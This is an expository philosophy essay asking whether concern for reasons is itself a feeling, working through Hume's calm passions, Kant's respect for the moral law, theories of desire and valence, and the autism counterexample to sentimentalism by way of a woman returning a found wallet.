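# Whether concern for reasons is itself a feeling: Hume's calm passions and Kant's respect for the moral law

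## The question and the senses of "feeling" it turns on

Moral psychology is a field of philosophy and psychology that studies how people come to judge acts right or wrong and what moves them to act on those judgments. One of its oldest disputes is whether feeling must play a part in this. For example, a woman finds a wallet on a train seat, containing cash and a card with an address. Nobody sees her pick it up. She walks ten minutes out of her way to push it through the owner's letterbox, because it belongs to him. She is thinking about dinner on the way, and if asked what she was feeling, she would truthfully say that she noticed nothing in particular.

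David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, would have said that a passion did move her, but was so calm that she mistook it for reason. Immanuel Kant, writing in Prussia a generation later, would have said that her awareness of the moral law produced a feeling, which he called respect. Both attribute a feeling to a woman who reports none, though they agree on little else about her. Whether either is justified depends partly on what "feeling" means, and the word has at least four meanings that are easy to confuse.

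### Acting on a reason

The finder was motivated by a reason, which means that a consideration moved her to act because she took it to count in favour of the act. Her consideration was that the wallet belonged to someone else. If she had returned it because she spotted a camera above the seat, she would still have acted on a reason, though a less creditable one. If she had accidentally posted it with her own letters, the owner might have got it back, but she would not have returned it for a reason.

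Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgment or moral motivation depends on feeling. A sentimentalist about motivation thinks that knowing whose wallet it was would not have moved the finder to get up unless she had also felt something about it. Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, describes the general outlook as the view that human reactions such as admiring, detesting and blaming are what is fundamental in ethics, and that nobody need look for a moral law that binds all rational creatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) separates sentimentalist claims about what explains moral thoughts, what those thoughts consist in, what makes them true and how anyone knows them. A philosopher can hold one of these claims without the others.

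Early sentimentalists also disagreed about motives. Francis Hutcheson, who taught in Glasgow shortly before Hume wrote, thought that the moral sense approves above all of "the general calm desire of the happiness of others", so the finder's best motive would have been goodwill towards the owner. The Earl of Shaftesbury, Hutcheson's predecessor, thought that a virtuous person does something because it is worthy and honest, out of a liking for honesty that arises on reflection. The finder acted because the wallet belonged to the owner, without thinking about how happy he would be, so she looks more like Shaftesbury's agent than Hutcheson's.

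Evidence about moral judgment does not necessarily apply to motivation. The philosopher Joshua May, whose criticism of sentimentalism is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people's moral judgments shift only slightly when experimenters provoke an unrelated emotion, such as disgust at a foul smell. He concludes that reasoning, often fast and unconscious, usually explains the judgments. Sentimentalists can answer that their main evidence is that people condemn the sorts of thing that anger or disgust them anyway. Whoever is right, the finder could have reached her verdict by reasoning and still have needed a feeling to start walking.

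Rationalism is the view that moral judgment and motivation can come from reason, without a prior feeling or desire. In *Reid's Ethics*, Cuneo (2026) lists Samuel Clarke, William Wollaston and Richard Price as its usual early modern representatives. A rationalist thinks that the finder could see that the wallet was another person's, see that this was a reason to return it, and return it. *Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse* describes a similar character from Kant, someone who does great kindnesses out of commitment to the good of others, whatever their own feelings about it.

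The word "prior" in the definition matters. According to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, various rationalists accept that nobody acts intentionally without a desire to do the act, but add that a belief can produce the desire. On this view, believing that a $200 donation to Oxfam is a moral obligation can directly give rise to a desire to make it. So a sentimentalist who shows that a person who sees a reason also has a desire has not yet refuted the rationalist. For that, the desire must have existed before she saw the reason, or at least have come from something other than seeing it.

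Moral judgments seem to motivate people in a way that most beliefs do not, and both camps are trying to explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* illustrates the difference with medicine. A person can believe that an antibiotic is the best cure for a certain infection and not be moved by that belief, unless they also have the infection and either want to be cured or judge that treatment is called for. The finder's belief that the wallet is brown can likewise leave her unmoved, but her judgment that she ought to return it does seem to move her. The dispute is over whether a feeling accounts for this difference.

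### Four things the claim can mean

Affect is the technical word for the family of states that includes emotions, moods, pleasure and displeasure. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) counts several kinds of state as affective: bodily states like pain and tiredness, bodily pleasures like drinking when thirsty, emotions like grief and fear, felt desires, and moods like anxiety and cheerfulness. Whether calling the finder's motive a feeling places it in this family depends on which of the following senses of "feeling" the speaker has in mind.

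A feeling can be a felt episode, which happens at a particular time and has a distinctive quality for the person undergoing it, such as a pang of guilt or a wave of pity. The American psychologist William James built a theory of emotion on this sense in 1884. According to James, a person perceives or thinks of some exciting fact, the body changes (the heart speeds up, the legs tense), and the emotion is the feeling of those changes as they occur. In this sense, the finder's motive was a feeling only if she had a felt episode that she failed to notice. Her report is evidence against this but does not rule it out, because people can overlook faint experiences when their minds are elsewhere.

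A feeling can also be a state with valence, a pleasant or unpleasant character. Walicki (2026), in *Pleasantness of a Different Kind*, defines valence this way for experiences. Emotion researchers use the term more loosely. *Appraising valence* points out that they describe both whole emotions and single aspects of them as "positive" or "negative", and that confusing the two causes problems. For example, an angry person may find the anger itself rather enjoyable but its object hateful.

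Carruthers argues that valence need not be felt, although an unpleasantness that nobody feels sounds like a contradiction. The argument rests on what valence does. Valence feeds into decisions when a person imagines the alternatives and responds to each. It drives learning, since an outcome that turns out better than expected raises the value that the brain attaches to outcomes of that kind. It also biases attention, helping to select which stimuli enter consciousness. If valence can attach to a state that is still unconscious and help to make it conscious, then valence itself need not be conscious. A sentimentalist could use this to suggest that perhaps, for a quarter of a second, the finder pictured keeping the wallet, and the picture's slight negative valence tipped her decision before she noticed anything. The suggestion is coherent, but nothing in the story of the wallet supports it.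 Moreover, the wide agreement that Carruthers reports among scientists is about intuitive decisions, the kind people make without reasoning in words. Carruthers accepts the further thesis that valence underlies reflective decisions as well, but attributes it only to "some".

The finder's motive would also depend on what valence is. On one theory, which Carruthers calls imperativism, negative valence is a command directed at the experience itself, in effect "less of this!". If that is right and all decisions rest on valence, then everybody always acts to secure certain experiences for themselves, and the finder was sparing herself discomfort. Carruthers defends the rival theory, evaluativism, on which valence represents something as good or bad. On that theory, her negative response could represent keeping the wallet as bad, and she need not have been acting for her own comfort.

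In a third use, a feeling is an emotion, meaning an evaluative and bodily response to something. In the standard example, a frightened hiker meets a bear and appraises it as dangerous. The hiker's heart rate climbs, face changes, attention narrows and legs get ready to run, and all this feels unpleasant. Theorists mostly agree that a typical episode has these components but disagree about which are essential. The entry on emotion in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sorts their answers into feeling theories, like James's; motivational theories, which identify an emotion with a readiness for a certain kind of action; and evaluative theories, which identify it with a judgment or perception of value. An emotion may also go unfelt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) includes an unconscious fear of failing in life among the things people ordinarily call emotions.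 It also gives hostility as an example of an emotion that is a standing disposition rather than an event.

On an evaluative theory, anger might be the judgment that someone has wronged me. It doesn't follow that the finder's judgment that keeping the wallet would wrong its owner was also an emotion. Many evaluative judgments are not emotions. A judge can find a contract unfair, for example, without feeling any emotion about it. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, judgment theorists therefore have to add a further component, such as a feeling or a motivation, to distinguish the judgments that are emotions. The dispute is over whether the finder's judgment had such a component.

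Last, "feeling" can mean a desire in the functional sense, which is any state that disposes an agent to bring something about, whether or not the agent feels it. This is the loosest of the four senses and the most likely to cause confusion. In the most widely held theory of desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) presents it, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about, and the urges, pleasant anticipation and recurring thoughts that often go with wanting are side effects. The finder plainly had a desire in this sense, because she was disposed to get the wallet back to its owner. If his building had been locked, she would have looked for a bell or a neighbour.

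Critics complain that the theory counts too many states as desires. One of their cases is a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and whose nerves then dispose him to serve that way, even though he does not want to double fault. A more relevant complaint comes from philosophers who think that judging an act good or obligatory can dispose a person to do it without any desire in the ordinary sense. For them, the theory erases the distinction at issue, between such judgments and desires. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then of course there is a desire whenever anyone acts. That claim does not help the sentimentalist, because the rationalist can accept it too.

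Some of those critics have tried to restore the distinction by appealing to pleasure. They suggest that a person moved by desire enjoys the thing desired or eagerly anticipates it, while a person moved only by a judgment of goodness does not. That leads to a second theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. This theory does connect desire with affect, but it doesn't show that a feeling moved the finder. If she would be mildly pleased to hear that the owner had his wallet back, she has the disposition, and so the desire, even though she felt no pleasure on the walk.

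Sentimentalists use their terms so broadly that it is easy to slide from one of these meanings to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a deliberately liberal definition of "sentiment" that includes emotions, feelings, affects, desires, plans and dispositions to have any of them. This is reasonable for surveying a large family of theories. But under this definition the finder's plan to stop at the owner's house is already a sentiment, and inferring that she felt something is a large step that needs its own argument.

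### Direction of fit

If how a state feels can't explain what makes it a desire, the usual explanation is its direction of fit. Beliefs aim to match the world, whereas desires aim to change the world to match them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who compared a shopper's list of what to buy with the list a detective makes while following the shopper and recording what goes into the basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper corrects the basket.

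Michael Smith, the best-known recent defender of a Humean theory of motivation, turned the metaphor into a claim about how states of mind behave. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, quotes and criticises his account. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not so, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about. The finder believed that the wallet was a stranger's, but she would have stopped believing it if she had opened the wallet and found her own library card inside. She also wanted the owner to have it. When she saw that he did not, she still wanted him to have it, so she went to his door.

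From this Smith argues that motivation always needs a desire. By a motivating reason he means the psychological state that explains an action, made up of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Having such a reason involves having a goal, having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit, and being in such a state is desiring. So anyone who acts for a reason has a desire. Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that the person has a desire in the functional sense, because no premise mentions what anything feels like, whether it is pleasant, or what the body is doing.

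The last step can also be challenged. Smith holds that no single state could have both directions of fit, because it would have to both disappear and persist in response to the same perception. Bromwich replies that this follows only if both directions concern the same content. The finder's belief that returning the wallet is right would disappear if she found a decisive reason to think it false, as a belief should. The same belief might also dispose her to return the wallet, and returning the wallet is a different content from the proposition that returning it is right. Philosophers sometimes call states with both directions of fit "besires". Bromwich thinks they are just ordinary moral beliefs, and argues that all beliefs can motivate without help from an independent desire. If that is correct, the state that acted as the finder's desire might have been a belief, and so even further from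 a feeling.

Philosophers disagree about what the metaphor of direction of fit means. Some think it concerns what ought to conform to what, others what tends to cause what, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little sign of a coming consensus. The rough version is enough to suggest that emotions fit the world in the way beliefs do. When someone is afraid of a harmless spider, for example, the fear is what should change. A motivational theorist can reply that an emotion has both directions of fit at once. Even so, showing that a motive has a desire's direction of fit does not show that it is an emotion, since the evaluative half would need separate evidence.

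### Thirst, a resolution and the wallet

Thirst is a useful comparison with the wallet case because it is plainly a feeling. A thirsty walker has a dry mouth, dislikes it, and is disposed to find water. Thirst is therefore a felt episode, a state with valence, and a desire in the functional sense. It is not an emotion in the way that fear of the bear is. Noba's *Drive States*, a psychology teaching text, distinguishes hunger and thirst from other affective and emotional states. It classes them as drive states, affective experiences that motivate organisms towards goals generally good for survival and reproduction. According to Carruthers, the process that evaluates a drink takes the body's dehydration into account, whereas the appraisal in fear concerns only something external, the bear. A hospital patient who has to drink a litre of water before a scan may be just as strongly disposed to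 drink as the walker, but find every mouthful unpleasant.

*How thirst compels* (Fulkerson 2023) argues that thirst motivates through a variety of flexible strategies and that no single mechanism accounts for its force, so the dryness of the mouth does not simply push the walker to the tap. Carruthers makes a related point about affect in general. He argues that the appraisal that starts an affective state produces its valence and its tendency to act separately, and that neither produces the other, although the two interact afterwards. If that is right, even an undoubted feeling can contain a tendency to act that is distinct from its pleasantness or unpleasantness. The presence of such a tendency in the finder would then be poor evidence that she was in a valenced state.

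A long-held resolution is different again. Suppose a man gave up alcohol twenty years ago. At a wedding he turns his glass upside down as the waiter comes round, without breaking off his conversation. He has had a desire not to drink, in the functional sense, for two decades, mostly while asleep or thinking of other things. Philosophers call a desire standing while it plays no part in the person's mental life, and occurrent when it does, as when he turns the glass. He need not feel anything at that moment. A motive is not a feeling just because a feeling helped produce it. The man's resolution may have begun in shame or in fear for his health, and those emotions may have faded since while the resolution remained. The same could be true of the finder, whose parents may have scolded her over a stolen toy when she was five.

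Two views about desire, taken together, would conflict with this description of the man. Some philosophers hold that standing desires are only dispositions to produce real ones, and some hold that every occurrent desire is part of conscious life. If both are right, he either felt something as he turned the glass or had no desire to turn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt each view. Standing desires help to explain what catches people's attention and what delights them, which counts against the first. Against the second, desires concern how things should be while conscious experience concerns how they are, so their directions of fit seem to clash. These reasons are respectable but not decisive, and a philosopher who rejects them must say that much steady, principled behaviour comes with feelings that nobody remarks on.

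The finder resembles the man at the wedding much more than the thirsty walker. She had a desire in the functional sense but, as far as she could tell, no felt episode. We cannot tell from her report whether her state had a valence she didn't notice, or was a mild emotion with some bodily component that an instrument might have detected. These are empirical possibilities, and a serious claim that her motive was a feeling has to rest on one of them.

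### Autism and the argument to be tested

The same question arises in a debate about psychopathy and autism. In *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, Wonderly describes psychopathy as a personality disorder involving a tendency towards antisocial behaviour, shallow affect, lack of empathy and an inability to feel guilt. Many writers have attributed a lack of empathy to autistic people as well. Yet psychopaths seem to have no moral concern while autistic people have strong moral convictions, according to the philosopher Victoria McGeer's work, as reported in Miller's review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 3*. *Autism, Morality and Empathy* raises the question of why the two groups differ so much if empathy is the basis of morality. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, Kennett (2002) argues that the moral thinking of high-functioning autistic people supports a Kantian account of moral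 agency over a Humean one, and she names "reverence for reason" as the core moral motive. McGeer replies that autistic people have other affective states to draw on, and other critics doubt that they lack empathy.

That puzzle involves two claims. The empathy thesis holds that moral agency requires empathy. The affect thesis is the wider claim that moral motivation requires some affect, though not necessarily empathy. People have used the empathy thesis to reach the harsh conclusion that autistic people have deficient moral agency. They usually reason that autistic people have an empathy deficit and that empathy is necessary for moral agency. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) sets out this reasoning and questions it. Kennett argues instead that autistic people are evidently moral agents despite their impaired empathy, so moral agency does not require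 empathy.

"Empathy" is ambiguous in these arguments. Critical Neurodiversity describes a deficit in cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what is in other minds. The empathy that matters to a follower of Hume is sharing what another person feels, which Hume called sympathy. Only the second is a kind of affect. A person could be bad at working out that a colleague is upset and still be distressed on learning of it. To compare the two theses, this report uses "empathy" to mean the sharing of feeling. Anyone who accepts the empathy thesis is then at least close to accepting the affect thesis, but it is possible to accept the affect thesis and reject the empathy thesis.

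The autism counterexample, as it is convenient to call it, goes a step beyond Kennett's point about empathy. It is the argument that autistic people are moral agents despite impaired empathy, and that sentimentalism is therefore false. There is a gap in it. A sentimentalist can give up the empathy thesis and fall back on the affect thesis, holding that autistic people are moved by some feeling other than empathy. To cut off this retreat, the defender of the counterexample has to say that what moves them involves no feeling of any relevant kind. Kennett's candidate for what moves them is a concern to act on reasons, the same concern that the finder seems to show. A sentimentalist may then reply that this concern is itself a feeling, and call on Hume or Kant in support. Set out in steps, the reply is this:

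1. The autism case refutes the affect thesis only if concern for reasons involves no affect.
2. Hume or Kant shows that concern for reasons is an affect.
3. So the autism case does not refute the affect thesis.

The conclusion follows if "affect" keeps one meaning throughout. If it means desire in the functional sense, step 2 is easy to defend but the conclusion is uninteresting, because the counterexample already depends on autistic people being disposed to do what they think right. If it means a felt episode, the conclusion would be interesting, but step 2 has to account for the finder and everyone like her. The most promising readings are valence and emotion, on which a motive could count as affective without the agent noticing.

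The word "shows" in step 2 is also strong. Hume and Kant each classify a certain motive as a passion or a feeling. This classification may record a discovery about the motive, or it may follow from a theory that has already ruled out every alternative. In that second case, a rationalist has no reason to accept it.

Suppose that step 2 fails and concern for reasons is free of affect. The counterexample would still need more than step 1, because it also requires that this concern be what actually moves autistic people when they act morally. McGeer suggests that a strong desire for order lies behind their respect for rules. If so, the affect thesis could survive without relying on Hume or Kant.

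A sentimentalist who appeals to Kant to protect the affect thesis does not protect the idea that feeling comes first, which is what most sentimentalists wanted. Rationalism excludes a prior feeling or desire, but on Kant's account respect is a feeling that reason produces. If moral motivation always involved respect and nothing else affective, the affect thesis and rationalism would both be true.

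Even if the argument from Hume or Kant is sound, it does not support the empathy thesis. In a commentary that Miller summarises, the philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont and the psychologist Uta Frith set out four statements that cannot all be true: empathy is the only source of morality; people with no empathy should have no morality; people with autism show a lack of empathy; people with autism show a sense of morality. A philosopher who wants to keep the first two has to dispute one of the last two, and de Vignemont and Frith think that both are open to doubt. A philosopher who argues from Hume or Kant disputes neither, but accepts that autistic people can be moral agents with impaired empathy and explains this by a different affect. That amounts to conceding that the empathy thesis is false.

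## Hume's calm passions

Hume's account of motives like the wallet finder's comes mainly from *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Scholars cite it by book, part, section and paragraph, so 2.3.3.8 means Book 2, part 3, section 3, paragraph 8. In Book 2, *Of the Passions*, Hume complains that philosophers and ordinary people alike talk of a combat between reason and passion, and think people virtuous only so far as reason wins. Wright (2009), in *Motivation*, traces this picture to Plato, who thought that the rational part of the soul should rule the rest, and names Samuel Clarke as Hume's more direct target. Clarke blamed every vice on some unreasonable appetite or ungoverned passion. On his view, a finder who kept the wallet would have let greed overrule her reason.

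Hume replies that reason cannot fight passion because it has no force of its own. At 2.3.3.1 he sets out to prove that reason alone never supplies "a motive to any action of the will" and can never oppose passion in directing the will.

### Why reason alone cannot move anyone

Hume uses "reason" to mean the faculty that judges truth and falsehood. At 2.3.3.2 he says we use it to work out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and to infer matters of fact from experience, chiefly what causes what. Mathematics affects conduct only by helping us reason about causes. A merchant, for example, adds up his account with a customer only because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt.

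Reasoning about causes does not start an action either, Hume argues in Treatise 2.3.3.3. The prospect of pain or pleasure from something makes a person averse to it or inclined towards it, and this feeling then spreads to whatever the person finds to be its causes or effects. Someone who dreads toothache may come to want a dental appointment. Reasoning extends their concern about the toothache to the appointment, but it does not create that concern. Learning of the connection would not move a person who cared about neither.

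The finder did some reasoning of this kind when she worked out that the card gave the owner's address, that the street was ten minutes away, and that the wallet would be safer in his letterbox than on the seat. If Hume is right, these conclusions would not have led her to act unless she already cared about something they affected.

The argument works only if Hume has listed everything reason can do. The person who found the wallet also judged that she had a reason to return it because it belonged to someone else. A rationalist will say that she discovered this by reason too, and that the discovery moved her. Hume's division excludes such a discovery, and he doesn't argue for excluding it in his section on motives. He doesn't ask whether reason can discover moral differences until Book 3.

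### Why reason cannot oppose a passion

At 2.3.3.4 Hume infers his claim about opposition from his claim about motives. He holds that only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse. If reason could supply one, it could also produce an action by itself when nothing opposed it, and he thinks he has just shown that it cannot. So if the finder had felt tempted by the cash and had resisted, strictly speaking something other than reason would have opposed the temptation. Here Hume writes his best-known sentence on the subject, "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." The inference is good, but it gives no independent support, since anyone who rejects the argument about motives can reject this one too.

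Hume expected readers to find the conclusion extraordinary, so at 2.3.3.5 he added a separate argument. A passion, he writes, is an "original existence", meaning it is not a copy of anything. The belief that the wallet is brown represents the wallet, and is false if the wallet is black. But according to Hume, being angry no more represents another object than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. An idea contradicts truth or reason only when it disagrees with the thing it copies. Passions copy nothing, so they cannot contradict reason.

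Hume concludes from this that passions are unreasonable only in a loose sense, when they rest on a false belief about what exists or when the person chooses means that will not work. Even then, the judgment is at fault. He says at 2.3.3.6 that he would not be going against reason if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Because passions can depend on beliefs, they sometimes seem to give way to reason. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it without a struggle once someone convinces him that it tastes foul, since his desire depended on the mistake.

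Merivale (2014), in *An Enquiry Concerning the Passions*, judges the argument from original existence valid but nearly worthless. Its premises are that only falsehood is contrary to reason and that passions are neither true nor false. Clarke could deny the first by saying that moral wrongness is also contrary to reason, or the second by saying that a passion is false when it is morally wrong. Hume gives him little reason to accept both premises. Merivale also notes that Hume left the argument out of his later book on morals and his *Dissertation on the Passions* (1757), although the *Dissertation* restates much of the rest of the section. Hume is unlikely to have cut it to save space, since the relevant part of the *Dissertation* would have been its shortest even with the argument included. Merivale thinks that Hume had seen how weak the argument was.

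Hume's claim that passions represent nothing is also open to question, since he himself says that pride always has the self as its object. Garrett, in *Hume's Geography of Feeling in A Treatise of Human Nature*, explains that for Hume a passion is directed at its object by an associated idea. The idea represents the object, and the passion is a simple feeling that accompanies it. Evaluative theories of emotion deny this, as does Carruthers, who holds that valence represents things as good or bad. Even if passions do represent things, Hume's account of motivation could survive, because his claim that reason alone moves nobody does not depend on their representing nothing.

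### What makes a passion calm

Hume argues that reason never opposes passion, and at 2.3.3.8 he explains why people so often think they have felt it do so. Reasoning usually produces no noticeable emotion. Certain desires produce very little, and are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation." People who sort their states of mind by how those states feel therefore mistake these desires for reason.

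Hume's calm passions are feelings as well as desires in the functional sense. He divides everything in the mind into impressions and ideas, matches this distinction to the one between feeling and thinking, and counts passions as impressions. So when he attributes a calm passion to the finder, he means that she had a feeling as well as a disposition to get the wallet home.

The finder could have had a calm passion and still truthfully reported feeling nothing, if Garrett is right. He separates two things that Hume calls "emotion", a mental feeling such as grief or hope and the agitation that often comes with it. Two colleagues may want the same promotion, for example, but only one may be so agitated that her heart pounds when she thinks about it. Garrett thinks that people can still notice a calm passion by how it feels, but that without agitation they are less conscious of it and less able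 to remember it afterwards. On this reading, Hume is committed to the view that the finder had a faint feeling that she overlooked or forgot. This leaves open whether anyone has observed such feelings or Hume assumed them to save his theory.

Hume distinguishes calm from violent feelings in two ways that are easy to confuse. At 2.1.1.3 he sorts kinds of feeling. The sense of beauty and deformity is calm, while love, hatred, grief, joy, pride and humility are violent. He admits that this division is far from exact, because music can overwhelm a listener and a passion can fade until it is almost imperceptible. At 2.3.3.8 he says that some particular desires are calm even though they are "real passions". Merivale and Garrett both separate the two distinctions. The second is the one that matters here, and in that sense calm passions are not a separate class. A man's resentment of a shop that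 cheated him can be calm, if he quietly stops buying there, or violent, if he goes back to shout at the manager.

Hume divides calm desires into two kinds. Some are instincts, such as benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children. The other kind is the general appetite to good and aversion to evil, "consider'd merely as such". At 2.3.9.8 he says that some passions, such as the desire for one's friends to be happy, come from a natural instinct that nobody can explain. Satisfying such a desire brings pleasure, but the prospect of pleasure does not cause the desire. According to Garrett, the general appetite to good instead results when the mind's basic tendency to seek pleasure and avoid pain operates on the bare idea of something good. It is calm because abstract ideas affect the imagination only weakly.

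### Calm is not the same as weak

A passion's violence is how much it disturbs the person who has it, and its strength is how much it influences what they do. An airline passenger's fear is violent but weak if turbulence terrifies her and she books another flight the next day. A father's concern that his children eat properly may shape his shopping, cooking and working hours for fifteen years and hardly ever agitate him. Hume says that a passion that has become "a settled principle of action" commonly stops producing any noticeable agitation (2.3.4.1). Custom and the passion's own force have made everything else give way to it, so it no longer meets the opposition that causes much of the disturbance.

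Custom can make a motive stronger as well as quieter. At 2.3.5.5 Hume says that repetition increases active habits and diminishes passive ones. A nurse who dresses wounds every day may feel less distress at them each month and become quicker to help. The finder may have been thrilled with herself the first time she handed in a lost glove at school, and felt little by the twentieth. The man who turned down his glass at the wedding fits this description too.

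Distance also makes passions calm, so a good that would excite a violent passion when near produces only a calm one when remote. Hume remarks that people are more upset by a broken mirror at home than by a house burning down hundreds of leagues away (2.3.7.3). He thinks distance in time has a greater effect than distance in space. A man will listen to talk about what will happen to him tomorrow, but not about his condition in thirty years.

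Custom and distance explain different things, however. Distance makes an idea fainter in the imagination, which tends to make the passion both calm and weak as a motive. The owner of the wallet was a stranger whose dismay the finder never saw. Distance can explain why any concern she had for him was calm, but it also suggests that it would have been too weak to take her ten minutes out of her way. To explain why she went, Hume would do better to appeal to custom and say that she had a settled habit of dealing honestly with other people's things.

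Hume says that when two passions conflict, a new agitation arises and makes the stronger passion more violent (2.3.4.5). Inoue (2013), in *The causes of the calm and the violent passions in Hume's Treatise*, takes a puzzle about this from the Hume scholar Annette Baier. If opposing a violent passion should make a calm one violent, a calm passion could hardly ever win while still calm. Baier suggests that by "calm" Hume usually means typically calm, so that calm passions can still become violent when they meet resistance. The finder's case does not raise the problem, because nothing in the story suggests that she was tempted. If her rent had been overdue and the wallet full of cash, Hume should expect her to have felt the pull of both honesty and the money.

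Hume defines strength of mind (2.3.3.10) as the prevalence of the calm passions over the violent ones. A student who leaves a warm bed at six to revise has it, at least that morning. Clarke would say that her reason overcame her desire, while Hume would say that a calm desire to pass overcame a livelier desire for warmth. Hume adds that nobody has strength of mind so consistently that they never yield. His definition doesn't require the calm passion to be admirable. He lists resentment among the calm passions, so a man who waits patiently for ten years to ruin a rival also has strength of mind.

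Hume thinks that violent passions generally have more influence than calm ones, though he says at 2.3.8.13 that calm passions can control violent ones when supported by reflection and resolution. He advises that anyone who wants to push a man into doing something will usually do better to work on the man's violent passions.

### Hume's debt to Hutcheson

Much of this came from Francis Hutcheson. Merivale explains that Hutcheson distinguished two kinds of reason for an action. An exciting reason is a truth that moves the agent to act, as "wealth buys pleasures" moves a lover of luxury. A justifying reason is a truth that leads people to approve of the action, such as that risking one's life in a just war protects one's countrymen. Hutcheson argued that every exciting reason depends on an affection, because every reasoned action has an end and nobody has an end without some affection or desire.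 Merivale regards this as the first clear statement of what philosophers now call the Humean theory of motivation.

Hume also adapted Hutcheson's contrast between calm and violent motives. Hutcheson used "passion" only for motives that involve a confused sensation and fix the mind on the matter in hand, and called the calm ones "affections". Inoue points out that Hutcheson saw these as different types of motive, whereas Hume came to treat the same passion as calm at one time and violent at another. They also differed over why people call calm motives reasonable. Hutcheson's reason was that violent passions stop people thinking clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to 17th and 18th Century Theories of Emotions* adds that, for Hutcheson, people count as rational what they approve on reflection. Hume thought people call calm desires reasonable because they feel like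 reasoning.

Hutcheson could say that the finder's motive deserved to be called reasonable, because she would have approved of it if she had stopped to think. At 2.3.3.8, Hume says only that people like her are mistaken about which faculty is at work.

### "Reason" as a name for calm passion

Elsewhere Hume uses "reason" in its popular sense and says what he thinks it refers to. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of Book 3, he discusses how people judge one another's characters. They feel more for those close to them. A man may love his hard-working servant more than Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books, but he does not conclude that the servant is the better man. People would constantly contradict each other if each spoke only from his own position, so they adopt "general points of view" and correct for distance and self-interest, just as they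 allow for distance when a face looks less beautiful from twenty paces.

People's feelings often fail to follow their judgment. Hume says in the Treatise (3.3.1.18) that people then settle for remarking that reason requires impartial conduct, though they can seldom bring themselves to it. By "reason" they mean "a general calm determination of the passions" based on a distant view or on reflection.

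In the *Dissertation*, Hume applies this to honesty. When people say that a man keeps to justice "from reason", they mean that he has a calm regard for the public good, or for his character in his own eyes and those of others. Regard for the public good is an unlikely motive for the finder by Hume's own account, because he had written in the *Treatise* (3.2.1.11) that it is too remote and too sublime to move most people when they pay their debts or refrain from theft in ordinary life. It is possible that she was protecting her character, though only in her own eyes, since nobody saw her pick the wallet up. But the reason she gave was that the wallet belonged to him.

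### Honesty and the sense of duty

At 3.2.1.9 of the *Treatise*, Hume discusses a case much like that of the wallet. Someone has lent him money, the loan is due, and he asks what motive he has to repay it. For a person with a civilised upbringing, Hume says, it is enough to answer that he has a regard for justice and hates villainy. This answer describes the wallet's finder better than anything else in the *Treatise*.

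He denies, however, that a regard for honesty could have been the original motive for honest acts. He starts from the principle that an act gets its merit from the motive behind it. If the only motive for repaying a loan were that repaying is honest, the act would have to be honest before there was any motive to make it so. There must have been some other motive, and he considers the obvious candidates. Self-love, left to itself, is the source of injustice. Concern for the public cannot explain why a borrower should repay a secret loan that the lender wants repaid in secret. Kindness to the lender cannot explain repaying an enemy, a miser who will never use the money, or a rake whom it will harm. Kindness also cannot explain why the finder ought to return the wallet even to a rich and unpleasant man. Hume concludes that the sense of justice comes from education and human conventions.

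Hume holds that the sense of duty, once people have it, can still produce an action without any other motive (3.2.1.8). A man who feels no gratitude may hate himself for the lack and do what a grateful person would do, either to acquire gratitude by practice or to hide from himself that he has none. Hume insists only that human nature in general must contain the missing motive, since otherwise the man would have no virtue to imitate.

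The passage matters to the dispute about autism because in it a leading sentimentalist accepts that a person can do what is right without the feeling that normally prompts it. But it does not show that such a person acts without any feeling. Hume's ungrateful man is moved by self-hatred, which is not a calm feeling, and is pleased with himself afterwards, so he is not much like the finder, who was thinking about dinner.

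### Could any of these be a concern for reasons?

The finder's regard for honesty might explain what she did without being a concern for reasons as such. A person can care about property, promises or her health, and act on those concerns, without caring about reasons in general. Kennett's reverence for reason is wider, because someone who has it will change what she does whenever she sees that the considerations favour a change, whether they concern a stranger's wallet or her own pension. For Hume to show that this reverence is an affect, one of his passions must have reasons in general as its object.

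At 2.3.9.8 Hume explains good and evil as "in other words, pain and pleasure". If "good" instead meant whatever there is reason to pursue, the general appetite to good would be almost exactly a concern for reasons. A story he tells at 2.3.6.3 shows how far the appetite, as he explains it, can be from such a concern. The Athenian leader Themistocles announced that he had a plan that would greatly benefit the city but had to stay secret. The assembly sent Aristides, whom everyone trusted, to hear the plan, which was to burn the ships of the other Greek states. Aristides reported that nothing could be more advantageous or more unjust, and the people rejected it unanimously.

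Hume is not surprised that they did, because they knew of the advantage only in general terms, which tempted them less than a detailed description would have. In this story the appetite to good favoured burning the ships. In the finder's case it could just as well have favoured keeping the cash, and it would have been stronger if she had counted the notes and thought of a particular coat. Hume also holds at 2.3.3.6 that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer a lesser good to a greater one, so even a person who always chose the greater good would not be following reason in his strict sense.

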